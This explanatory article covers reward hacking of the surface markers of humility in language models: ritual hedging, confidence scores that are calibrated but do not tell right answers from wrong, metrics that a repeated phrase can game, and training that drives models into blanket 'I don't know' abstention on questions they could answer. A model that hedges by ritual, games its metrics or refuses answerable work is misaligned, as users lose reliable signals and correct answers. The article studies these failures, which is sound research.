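# Reward hacking of the surface markers of intellectual humility and careful deliberation in language models

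## What is the difference between being humble or careful and showing the signs of it?

Reward hacking means raising a measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Large language models learn much of their manner from rewards, some of which are given for signs of intellectual humility and careful thought, such as admitting doubt, stating how sure one is, and reasoning at length before answering. A model can show all of these signs without having the habits that usually produce them in people.

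Two models are asked what year work on the Suez Canal began, and both give the same correct reply: "I'm not certain, but I believe it was 1859." Suppose each model then answers a hundred questions of mixed difficulty and gets eighty right. Model A hedges on twenty answers and gets twelve of them wrong. It answers the other eighty plainly and gets eight wrong. Model B hedges on all hundred. Model A is therefore wrong 60% of the time when it hedges and 10% of the time when it doesn't, so a reader knows which answers to look up. A hedge from Model B doesn't change the chance of an error, which is 20% for all its answers.

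Model A has a disposition, which is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way for the right reason. In this case, the tendency is to doubt more when it is more likely to be wrong. Model B has only the surface marker, a visible feature of text that usually accompanies a disposition but can occur without it. A grader who scores one response at a time cannot tell the models apart from the Suez answer, because they differ in the pattern of their answers over many questions.

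Hedging words and outright refusals to answer ("I don't know") are one kind of marker. Another is verbalized confidence, the probability a model states that its answer is right. The last is visible reasoning, or chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer. A long chain of thought looks like deliberation and may be, but its length alone doesn't show whether the model deliberated.

### What humility requires beyond the words

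Philosophers had already drawn this distinction for people. *Intellectual Humility* (Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues, 2015) defines the trait as "proper attentiveness to, and owning of, one's intellectual limitations". Proper attentiveness means that a limitation comes to mind when, and only when, the occasion calls for it. Arrogant people miss their limitations, servile people see little else, and humility lies between the two. However modest Model B sounds, it doesn't meet this definition because it focuses too much on its limitations.

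Owning a limitation takes more than admitting it. One character in the paper acknowledges that his most cherished beliefs leave out relevant evidence, but keeps drawing inferences from them as if they were knowledge. Another, a student, concedes every weakness his teachers point out but cares about none of them. A chatbot does much the same when it opens with "I may be wrong about this" and then gives a drug dosage without checking it or offering an alternative. Baehr (2022), one of the four philosophers who proposed the definition, has since argued that owning one's limitations also shapes how one deals with other people.

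On this account, owning one's limitations includes caring about them and regretting them. Whether a language model can do either is an open question, but the distinction between disposition and marker does not depend on the answer. In the philosophical preprint *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) proposes treating machine humility as "functional dispositions in output". A humble model in this sense matches the uncertainty it expresses to its confidence, does not assert what it cannot justify, and cites sources for claims that depend on them.

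Whitcomb and colleagues describe a greedy manager at a company that values humility. He needs high ratings from his employees to win promotion, so he successfully cultivates the dispositions that make up humility. They conclude that he is humble but lacks the intellectual virtue, because he wants wealth and rank rather than truth. A model trained through reward might at best resemble this manager, and that would be enough for its users, because its expressions of doubt would still appear where doubt is warranted. Reward hacking resembles a different manager, who discovers that the phrase "I could be wrong" earns the same ratings and never develops the dispositions. The "right reason" in the definition of a disposition therefore means whatever triggers the behaviour, which need not be a noble motive.

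Psychologists run into the same difficulty when they try to measure humility in people. A review from the John Templeton Foundation (2020) warns that a measure that includes features that do not always accompany the trait will assess something else instead of the trait, or as well as it. In research on language technology, too, existing work on hedging does not distinguish performed hesitancy from genuine marking of uncertainty, according to *Saying More Than They Know* (2026).

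### Why developers reward the parts separately

Developers reward these unreliable signs mostly because they are easier to measure than wisdom. A developer can count hedges or compare stated confidence with results, but has no comparable score for wisdom. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a score is hard to build. Wise judgement depends on context, so a test must supply about as much detail as a real situation does, and it must assess the reasoning as well as the outcome. Work on machine metacognition (a model's monitoring and control of its own thinking) has therefore concentrated on whether confidence matches accuracy, which the paper calls "much more tractable".

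The same article divides the metacognitive side of wisdom into six strategies: intellectual humility, scenario flexibility, context adaptability, epistemic deference (willingness to defer to another's expertise), perspective seeking and viewpoint balancing. In its example of a cardiologist with a puzzling patient, the strategies depend on one another. She recognises that she does not understand the symptoms, so she calls in a junior colleague who knows the patient's history. She considers whether the patient's unusual situation limits what the colleague can contribute, and in the end adopts his view. A developer could still read the list as a set of separate parts and hope that they will add up. But a model with a separate reward for each step could write four fitting sentences without those connections.

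Johnson and colleagues point out that training usually scores outputs rather than the reasoning behind them, and that an output "may please a human judge for the wrong reasons". They suggest either training a model first to recognise when humility is called for and then how to act on it, or rewarding only the correct combination of strategy and output. Both approaches would link the signs of humility to situations that call for it. The article reports no experiment on either.

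### How a reward changes a model

In training by reward, the model, called the policy (a rule for choosing outputs), writes several responses to the same prompt. A scorer grades them, and an update to the model's weights makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the others less likely. This process repeats with new prompts. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it on medical and science questions, with sixteen responses to each prompt.

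In mathematics and programming, software can often do the scoring by checking the answer. Humility has no answer key, so developers turn to graders that read the text:

- A reward model learns from preference data, typically pairs of responses with a verdict on which is better, to score new responses. Those scores then train the policy.
- An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade another model's output.
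- A rubric is a list of written criteria that a judge scores separately and that a formula combines into one reward, often the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

Gunjal and colleagues turned to rubrics partly because preference-based reward models tend to "overfit superficial artifacts", such as response length and formatting quirks. They also want each criterion to be self-contained, so that a judge can assess it in isolation. This makes grading easier, but it also lets a judge credit an expression of doubt without checking whether the doubt was warranted.

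For the update step they used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against the others to the same prompt. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe it as the typical choice for training models to state their confidence. Each response receives an "advantage":

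advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, a negative one less.

For example, suppose a judge gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for acknowledging uncertainty. On an easy question, all four sampled responses are correct and two of them hedge, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1.1 and 1.1. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, which gives the plain answers an advantage of −1 and the hedged ones +1. Because correctness doesn't vary within the group, the hedging bonus determines the entire training signal, even though it is worth only a tenth of a correct answer. If all four responses to a hard question are wrong and two of them hedge, the advantages are the same. The reward therefore encourages hedging equally on both questions,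 although the developer wanted more of it only on the hard one.

A model is likely to learn the marker instead of the disposition when three conditions hold. First, the marker goes along with quality before training, which is why anyone would think of rewarding it. Careful writers, for example, tend to hedge their shakier claims. Second, the marker is easier to produce than the disposition. The model already writes "I may be mistaken" now and then, so training can reinforce the phrase early, whereas hedging in the right places requires the model to tell its likely errors from its likely successes. Third, the scorer counts the marker without comparing it with the outcome. A scorer that deducted points for hedges on right answers would penalize Model B on eighty questions in a hundred. Without such a penalty, training can spread the hedge to every answer, and the correlation that made it worth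 rewarding disappears.

### Calibration and discrimination

Stated probabilities allow a more exact comparison than words do. Suppose Model A gives 90% confidence when it answers plainly and 40% when it hedges, while Model B gives 80% every time.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers per bin:

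ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

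The Brier score is (c − z)², the squared difference between the model's stated confidence c and the outcome z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the average over many answers reflects both calibration and discrimination. The Brier score is the basis of a proper scoring rule, a reward whose expected value is highest when the model states the true probability.

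| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Mean Brier score | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but only Model A's confidence scores help anyone decide which answers to trust. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can reach zero ECE by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which gives right and wrong answers the same score. A developer who tracks only ECE could therefore mistake Model B for a success.

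Well-calibrated confidence scores do not guarantee honest wording either. DeVilling imagines a model that reports 70% confidence on each of fifty trivia questions and gets thirty-five right, but phrases every reply as "The answer is X." Its calibration is perfect, but anyone who relies on the wording will be wrong three times in ten. His objection is strongest when the number is only logged and users see just the prose. If the model shows its 70% beside the answer, much of the deception goes away.

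### What a disposition predicts

Being humble or careful has effects that an experimenter can test for, and the signs of humility or care can appear without them. The most direct effect is expressing more doubt where error is more likely. Whitcomb and colleagues list nineteen plausible predictions about humble people, including that they hold beliefs with the confidence their evidence merits. They do not claim that the predictions are true, since that would take empirical work.

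In language models, signs of humility can be unrelated to the disposition, or even appear more often where there is less reason for doubt. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), a study of a Classical Chinese language model, found uncertainty markers at an average rate of 8.3% on familiar kinds of question and 3.5% on unfamiliar ones, where the model confidently made things up. The paper attributes this to a courtly formula in the training texts, "This foolish minister does not know", which historical speakers used before giving a detailed and confident answer. The model appears to have copied both the formula and the setting in which it occurs. The evidence is thin, because the comparison rests on seven successive snapshots of one training run, and the paper itself calls the effect suggestive. Still, training on ordinary text, with no reward for humility, seems to have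 been enough to produce the marker without the disposition.

Numerical confidence can be nearly as unresponsive. Wang and colleagues trained the openly available model Qwen3-8B with a reward that included a penalty based on the Brier score. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the mathematics benchmark MinervaMath than on Math500, another mathematics benchmark, but its mean stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

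Being humble or careful should also affect the answer, whereas a marker of either can appear without changing it. On the account above, humble people are more willing to seek help and to revise a cherished belief when they learn of a reason to doubt it. Similarly, a humble model's doubt would lead it to look something up, ask a question or make a narrower claim. If a model is careful, its visible reasoning should help determine its conclusion, so changing a decisive step would tend to change what follows.

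Finally, a disposition should carry over to new domains, and research on people gives some reason to think this is a demanding test. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) separates humility about one's beliefs in general from humility about a specific issue, and notes that the effects of earlier interventions were often temporary or confined to particular issues. Similarly, a model that learned to doubt its arithmetic might be no more cautious about law. Its caution about arithmetic would still be real, but narrow. To pass the test, a model must express more doubt on the questions in the new domain that it is more likely to get wrong. A high rate of hedging is not enough, since Model B would hedge there too.

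## Do graders reward hedging, and do the hedges track the model's uncertainty?

Tests of reward models up to 2024 found that they penalized hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave an openly available OpenAssistant reward model questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with replies in thirty common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average. Strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", scored 0.82, and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", scored −1.86. A policy trained on these scores would earn more reward by dropping its hedges, whether or not it knew the capital.

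The penalty probably came from the preference data. In the datasets behind this reward model, Zhou and colleagues found weakeners in 5.02% of the responses that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so the annotators disliked doubt but didn't favour certainty. The difference in weakeners is small, yet the reward model scored plain replies almost six points above hedged ones. The same team also tested models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on a reward model of this kind. When asked to express their certainty, the models produced more weakeners than strengtheners before RLHF and more strengtheners than weakeners after it.

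Numerical confidence scores had a similar effect on reward models. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They appended a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy of a response and from 0 to 3 to another, then had reward models rate both. The models consistently preferred the copy with the higher confidence score, for both chosen and rejected responses, although the two copies did not differ in quality.

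Leng and colleagues also showed that the bias can be corrected. They fine-tuned a reward model to score chosen responses higher when they expressed high confidence, and rejected responses higher when they expressed low confidence. Training Llama3-8B with this reward model instead of the original lowered expected calibration error on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. The correction ties the reward for confidence to response quality, which is only a rough substitute for correctness because a chosen response just has to be better than the rejected one.

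These results do not establish how the LLM judges of 2026 treat hedges, because a developer can prompt a judge to favour, penalize or ignore them. Later models' behaviour is indirect evidence at best. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. A continuing penalty on hedges would produce this pattern, but so might the model's pretraining data or the instructions a company gives its product.

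### When a rubric asks for doubt

Developers have good reason to want more hedges than that. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game in which they could rely on an AI's answer or choose to look up the answer later. The players relied on nearly 90% of plain statements, about the same share as for answers with strengtheners, and chose to look up about 90% of hedged answers. A developer who wants users to check doubtful answers might therefore call for hedges in the specification of the model's behaviour, or add "acknowledges uncertainty" to a rubric.

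This can reverse the incentive without connecting it to actual doubt. Like the 0.1-point bonus in the earlier example, a fixed reward for hedging is the same on easy and hard questions. If it is smaller than the penalty that the rest of the reward still imposes, the policy earns most by never hedging, and if it is larger, by hedging every time. To restrict hedges to doubtful answers, the scorer has to take the outcome into account. If a hedge earns *a* on a wrong answer and costs *c* on a right one, and *p* is the probability that the answer is right, the expected gain is

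(1 − p) × a − p × c

This is positive only when *p* is below *a* ÷ (*a* + *c*). If *a* and *c* are equal, hedging helps only when the answer is more likely wrong than right.

Real judges are usually somewhere in between. An LLM judge would probably mark down a hedged answer to "What is 2 + 2?", so needless hedging is less likely to be rewarded on easy questions. On a difficult question, a judge that can't answer it correctly has little basis for deciding whether the doubt is justified.

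When graders reward hedging, a model can earn the reward with one stock phrase, such as "I could be mistaken, so please verify this", because the phrase fits every prompt. A specific doubt, such as which of two dates a source refers to, earns the reward only on the question it applies to. Each time the stock phrase is rewarded, the model becomes more likely to use it on every prompt. The result is ritual hedging, in which the model uses the phrase whether or not it is uncertain.

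People also hedge for reasons other than to express uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues review linguistic research showing that speakers hedge out of politeness, especially towards managers, teachers and parents, and to limit the damage if they are wrong. Ordinary text therefore contains many hedges that are weak evidence of how certain the speaker was, like the courtly formula that the Classical Chinese model reproduced.

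A direct test would be to train a policy on such a rubric and compare the frequency and variety of its hedges before and after. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Leng and colleagues ran this test, so the argument about the rubrics described here rests on their incentives.

Misplaced hedges do lead people to make worse decisions, though in the trivia game players recovered from them better than from false confidence. In one version, players saw five right answers with hedges among the first twenty questions. They made the correct choice in 66% of the early rounds but in 98% of the later ones, when the hedges were reliable. Players who instead saw five wrong answers with strengtheners reached only 86% in the later rounds. Each group had 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Players also recovered only after the hedges became reliable, which would not happen with a model that hedges every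 answer.

### Comparing the wording with the model's own certainty

If a hedge is only ritual, it will appear about as often when the model is sure as when it is unsure. Measuring this requires an estimate of the model's certainty that does not depend on its wording. Faithful calibration is agreement between expressed confidence and intrinsic confidence, whether or not the answer is right. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured it in sixteen models on ten datasets. Their procedure has four steps:

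1. An evaluator model splits the response into separate assertions.
2. The tested model answers the same question 20 more times. The evaluator checks whether each new answer supports each assertion. Intrinsic confidence is the share that do, with unclear cases counting as half.
3. An LLM judge rates how decisively the original response worded each assertion, from 0 to 1.
4. The researchers subtract the average gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence from 1.

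In symbols, for a response with N assertions:

faithfulness = 1 − (1 ÷ N) × Σ |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose a model writes, "Work on the Suez Canal began in 1859, and it probably opened in 1869." Of the 20 new answers, 18 support the first date and 12 support the second, so the model's intrinsic confidence is 0.9 in the first and 0.6 in the second. If the judge rates the plain claim at 1.0 and the "probably" claim at 0.7, both gaps are 0.1 and the response scores 0.9. Without "probably", the second gap would be 0.4 and the score would fall to 0.75.

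Converting words into numbers is a weak point in this procedure. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. On short answers, the MetaFaith judge's ratings correlated at 0.67 with human ratings. With a judge prompt from earlier research, the correlation was 0.21, so some older results may reflect the judge's errors as much as the model's wording.

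Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured the error of such conversions against human ratings of 1,622 statements. The earlier decisiveness prompt, run on GPT-5, had a typical error of about 17 points on a 100-point scale (mean squared error 278). A small model trained on human ratings had a typical error of about 7 points (mean squared error 51). But they had first discarded ratings far from the average for each confidence level, keeping 12,762 out of 50,000, so their test understates how much readers disagree about what a hedge means.

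If a model is sure of most answers in a test, averaging over all the answers can make it look faithful even if it never hedges. The MetaFaith study therefore groups answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence and gives each band equal weight in a score called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness in each band equals its intrinsic confidence there, and its cMFG is about 0.5.

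Most models did no better than that. Without instructions about uncertainty, their averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and many stated answers without hedging even when their sampled answers differed widely. Asking them to express uncertainty, using the best of several prompts for each dataset, raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

Later stages of training made little difference in Tulu 3, a family of models with versions released from each stage. Without an instruction, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.40 after supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), 0.40 after preference training and 0.38 after reinforcement learning. With the best instruction, the scores were 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55. The later stages may have made the model slightly better at hedging on request, but they did not improve its hedging when it had no instruction.

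### What a better prompt changes

MetaFaith proposes a remedy of the same name. A system prompt, which is an instruction that applies to every question, describes the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. On average across datasets, this raised cMFG by up to 0.24 compared with simply asking the model to express uncertainty. Human annotators preferred the resulting responses in 83% of comparisons.

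On PopQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.57 with the simple request, 0.69 when the prompt added only examples of hedges, and 0.75 with the full prompt. Two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the examples, without any mention of self-awareness.

A model could also score 0.75 by repeating one phrase regardless of its certainty. If Model B began every answer with a phrase that the judge rates at 0.5, the gap between that rating and the model's intrinsic confidence would be 0 when its confidence is 0.5 and grow to 0.5 when its confidence is 0 or 1. Across ten equally weighted bands, the average gap would be 0.25, which gives a cMFG of 0.75. That would match GPT-4o-Mini's result with the full prompt and beat the best average that any of the sixteen models reached with simpler prompts.

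This calculation assumes one assertion per answer and some answers in every band. It does not show that MetaFaith merely makes models repeat the same hedge. But a rise from 0.57 to 0.75 could come from better matching between hedges and certainty or from a drift towards middling language, and cMFG alone cannot distinguish the two. That requires checking whether different hedges go with different levels of certainty.

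### Do different hedges mean different things?

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests whether hedges track confidence in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, across 11 datasets. The test allows models to use hedges differently from people, because a reader could still learn what "perhaps" means from a model that consistently writes it when nearly certain. For each expression, Liu and Cohan averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over all the sentences containing it.

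These averages were close together. Their coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 across models. If the mean is 0.8 and the coefficient is 0.08, a typical hedge is only about 0.06 from the mean. A reader would then learn very little from the choice of "perhaps" over "most likely". Some larger models' hedges did form several distinct clusters, but within a narrow range of confidence.

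The ranking of expressions seemed more stable, but in most of the models this depended on counting the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets averaged 0.88, where 1 means an identical order, and dropped to 0.27 when the absence of a hedge was left out. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it dropped from 0.86 to 0.39, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B showed no drop. So in most of the models, the presence or absence of a hedge was informative across datasets, and the choice of hedge added little. A signal with only two values can still be useful, as Model A's was.

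Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style metacognitive prompt on four models, and the differences between hedges shrank in all four. The coefficient of variation fell from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama3.1-8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is consistent with part of the gain in cMFG coming from more uniform wording, although the study did not test that explanation.

Asking for hedges can still make them more informative about correctness. Tao and colleagues asked models questions with and without an instruction to hedge when unsure. On PopQA, the instruction raised the AUROC of the confidence expressed in words from 0.57 to 0.67 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.57 to 0.71 for Qwen3-235B. Refusals count as zero confidence in these figures, so they may account for some of the improvement. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found that results varied with the setting, from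 perfect use of words that weaken or strengthen a claim to use that ran opposite to correctness.

One reason for these difficulties may be that models are poor at putting a known probability into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions from another system, such as the probability of a flood, so the models did not have to judge their own uncertainty. The models chose from seven descriptions, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A second scale described how certain the prediction was.

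The models usually chose the same words for the same input, but their choices often did not follow the order of the numbers, especially on the second scale. Supplying the key figures directly, so the models had nothing to calculate, did not solve the problem. Most of the nine models were small, and the calibration score also penalized them for leaving some descriptions unused. Even so, a model could apparently have an accurate estimate of its own confidence and still choose the wrong hedge.

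### Training the number and leaving the words for later

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, separated the two tasks. In their method, RLMF, the model writes a confidence score after each sentence, and only these scores enter the faithfulness reward. Training uses GRPO with a composite reward, which is a weighted sum of four things:

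- faithfulness, or how well the scores match the model's intrinsic confidence
- factual calibration, or how well confidence matches correctness
- the accuracy of the answer
- adherence to the required format.

The method also asks the model to predict how faithful its own scores are. The actual level, F, is the share of sentences whose score lies within a set distance of the intrinsic confidence. The model's prediction, P, is a number from 0 to 1. The accuracy of this self-judgment is

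Z = 1 − (P − F)²

RLMF then adjusts each response's advantage. If the faithfulness reward is above the group's average, RLMF multiplies the excess by 1 + Z. It leaves any shortfall unchanged. The other rewards count as usual, and RLMF does not divide by the standard deviation.

Suppose a response earns 0.2 more for faithfulness than the group's average, and 90% of its scores are within the set distance. If the model predicted 80%, Z is 0.99 and the 0.2 becomes about 0.40. If it predicted 20%, Z is 0.51 and the 0.2 becomes about 0.30. Faithful responses therefore receive more reinforcement when their self-judgments are accurate. A response with below-average faithfulness gets no such increase, so a model can't benefit from correctly predicting that its scores are bad.

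After training on 2,000 PopQA questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.83 on cMFG\* across ten datasets, compared with 0.51 for the same reinforcement learning without the self-judgment factor. This 63% gain is the largest the paper reports. Llama3.1-8B scored 0.84 with that factor and 0.77 without it, a gain of 9%. cMFG\* is a revised measure that depends less on how a model's intrinsic confidence is distributed, so these scores can't be compared directly with the 0.75 for a single repeated phrase.

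Qwen's large gain comes mostly from better transfer to datasets it had not trained on. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it scored 0.75 on PopQA, its training dataset, but only 0.20 on HaluEval, a test of hallucination detection, and 0.32 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. With RLMF, it scored at least 0.82 on every dataset. This is encouraging, since a disposition should carry over to new domains. However, RLMF also gives faithfulness more weight relative to the other rewards, since even the poor prediction in the example multiplied the excess by 1.5. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning does not separate the effect of this extra weight from that of self-judgment.

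In a separate stage, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, turns the scores into hedges. It receives the response, a choice of suitable phrases for each score, and details such as the intended audience. Liu and colleagues keep this stage out of the reinforcement learning partly so that a developer can change the style without retraining, and partly to avoid repetitive hedges. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few outputs, and measures of faithful calibration do not penalize repeated hedges, so a policy trained on its wording could use the same phrase every time for a given level of confidence.

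Faithful Uncertainty Tuning fine-tunes a model on examples built from simple sentence templates. On manual inspection, the tuned model's responses repeated the same hedges and sentence structures, especially in longer texts. Human annotators found the rewritten RLMF responses more diverse in 98% of comparisons. The rewritten responses also remained faithful, scoring 0.82 on cMFG\* for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen.

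Variety alone would not fix ritual hedging, since a model could rotate through ten phrases at random. In RLMF, the score behind each hedge ties it to the model's certainty. But the hedges that readers see come from the second model, so the results do not show that the trained model would hedge well in its own words.

### What agreement between samples misses

All these studies estimate intrinsic confidence from agreement between repeated answers, which can be high even when the model is wrong. If a model has learned a false birth date and gives it 20 times out of 20, its intrinsic confidence is 1. Stating the date without a hedge then counts as perfectly faithful, and hedging would lower the score. Faithful calibration measures whether a model's wording matches its intrinsic confidence, so a model can score well and still mislead its users.

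The RLMF results show that a model's confidence scores can faithfully reflect its intrinsic confidence even when that confidence predicts correctness poorly. Liu and colleagues report a Brier score that compares intrinsic confidence with correctness, where lower is better. After RLMF, Llama had a Brier score of 0.26 and an accuracy of 41%. A constant confidence of 41% would score 0.41 × 0.59, or about 0.24, so by this measure Llama's intrinsic confidence predicted correctness slightly worse than a constant would. It may still have ranked the answers usefully, since the Brier score also penalizes confidence that is too high or too low overall. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the same model had a better Brier score, 0.20, but lower faithfulness. GPT-5 scored 0.19, only slightly better than the 0.21 a constant would score.

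Improving the match between confidence and correctness can also make a model's wording less faithful to its uncertainty. In the MetaFaith study, Liu and colleagues found that Fact-and-Reflection, a prompting method designed to make confidence match accuracy, cut GPT-4o-Mini's cMFG on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. They chose agreement as their measure of certainty after preliminary tests in which other estimates matched the models' wording poorly. This choice may make the models look more faithful than they are, because it favours the estimate that their wording already fits best.

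Agreement between stated and intrinsic confidence is even less trustworthy once it is rewarded. A policy can increase this agreement by changing the confidence it states, as intended, or by changing how much its answers vary. A policy that gives the same answer to a question every time and states 100% confidence is perfectly faithful, even if its answers are wrong. The rewards for accuracy and factual calibration in RLMF discourage this, but they may not always be strong enough to prevent it.

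Faithfulness and Brier scores can both improve while a model becomes much less accurate. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on randomly selected questions instead of those chosen using the model's self-judgments. Its faithfulness score, cMFG\*, still rose from 0.54 to 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%. Its Brier score improved from 0.31 to 0.18, which a model with that accuracy would also get by always stating 23% confidence. These figures do not show whether the model exploited the reward or simply deteriorated in training.

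## What happens when "I don't know" earns a reward?

Abstention, or declining to answer, is easier to reward than a hedge because software can recognise "I don't know" and, on questions with an answer key, check any answers the model gives. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with a ternary reward: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a fixed amount *r* for "I don't know".

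If *p* is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Abstaining always earns *r*, so it pays when *r* is greater than 2*p* − 1, which means

p < (1 + r) ÷ 2

With *r* = 0, the model does best to abstain when its chance of being right is below 50%. With *r* = 0.3, the threshold rises to 65%. A developer can also state a confidence threshold in the prompt and set the penalty for errors to match. Unlike a fixed bonus for hedging, this reward discourages needless caution, because a model that abstains gives up the chance to earn a point for a right answer. The best policy is therefore to abstain selectively, but training does not always produce this policy.

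### Selective and blanket abstention

Jha and colleagues added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option to MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B with GRPO, sampling eight responses per question. The last column below is the number of right answers divided by all answers given.

| Model | r | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
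|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 49% |
| Granite | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 50% |
| Granite | 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% | 71% |
| Granite | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Qwen | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% | 61% |
| Qwen | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 64% |
| Qwen | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% | 67% |
| Qwen | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% | 82% |

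At *r* = −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing right among four options, so abstaining never has a higher expected reward than answering. Neither model abstained at that setting.

A model's accuracy on the questions it answers helps to distinguish selective abstention from blanket abstention, in which the model declines regardless of its chance of being right. If a model abstained at random, the questions it answered would be no easier for it than the rest, and this accuracy would stay the same. Without the fifth option, the untrained Granite got 46.8% of questions right and the untrained Qwen got 67.5%. After training, accuracy on answered questions rose to 71% for Granite and 82% for Qwen, which suggests that both learned to abstain more often when they were likely to be wrong.

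Qwen still lost many right answers by abstaining at *r* = 0.3. Compared with the untrained model, its wrong answers fell by 22 points and its right answers by 19.5. If its knowledge did not change, it would have been right on about 47% of the questions it declined, which is below the 65% threshold. So on average, Qwen abstained roughly where abstaining would earn more reward than answering. But the test set had only about 100 questions, and Granite's 71% is based on about 21 answers.

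### Why Granite stopped answering

Granite's total abstention at *r* = 0.3 was probably not even the best policy available to it. This follows from simple arithmetic that is not in the paper. Had Granite kept the selective behaviour it learned at *r* = 0, it would have earned

0.15 × 1 + 0.06 × (−1) + 0.78 × 0.3 = 0.324

Always abstaining earns 0.3. The margin is so small that it would disappear if two of the fifteen right answers had been wrong.

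That small margin suggests why training may lose the selective policy. Before training, Granite with the fifth option got 44.8% right, 48.6% wrong and abstained on 6.6%, which would earn about −0.02. Abstaining on every question would raise the reward by 0.32, and choosing the right questions to answer would add only another 0.02. A model can therefore get nearly all of the available reward by saying "I don't know" more often on every question. Once all eight responses to a question abstain, they earn the same reward, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce and can't move the model back toward answering.

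In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed the same "abstention trap" in Llama-3.1-8B with *r* = 0. They looked at groups of responses to the same question that included both abstentions and answers. Early in training, most of these groups contained no right answers, so abstaining scored above the group's average as long as it earned more than a wrong answer. GRPO's scaling cancels out the size of *r*, as it did with the hedging bonus in the earlier example, so the developer's chosen threshold has no effect on these groups.

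Training on hard questions can teach a model to stop answering easy ones. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. The model's first token had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run where they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

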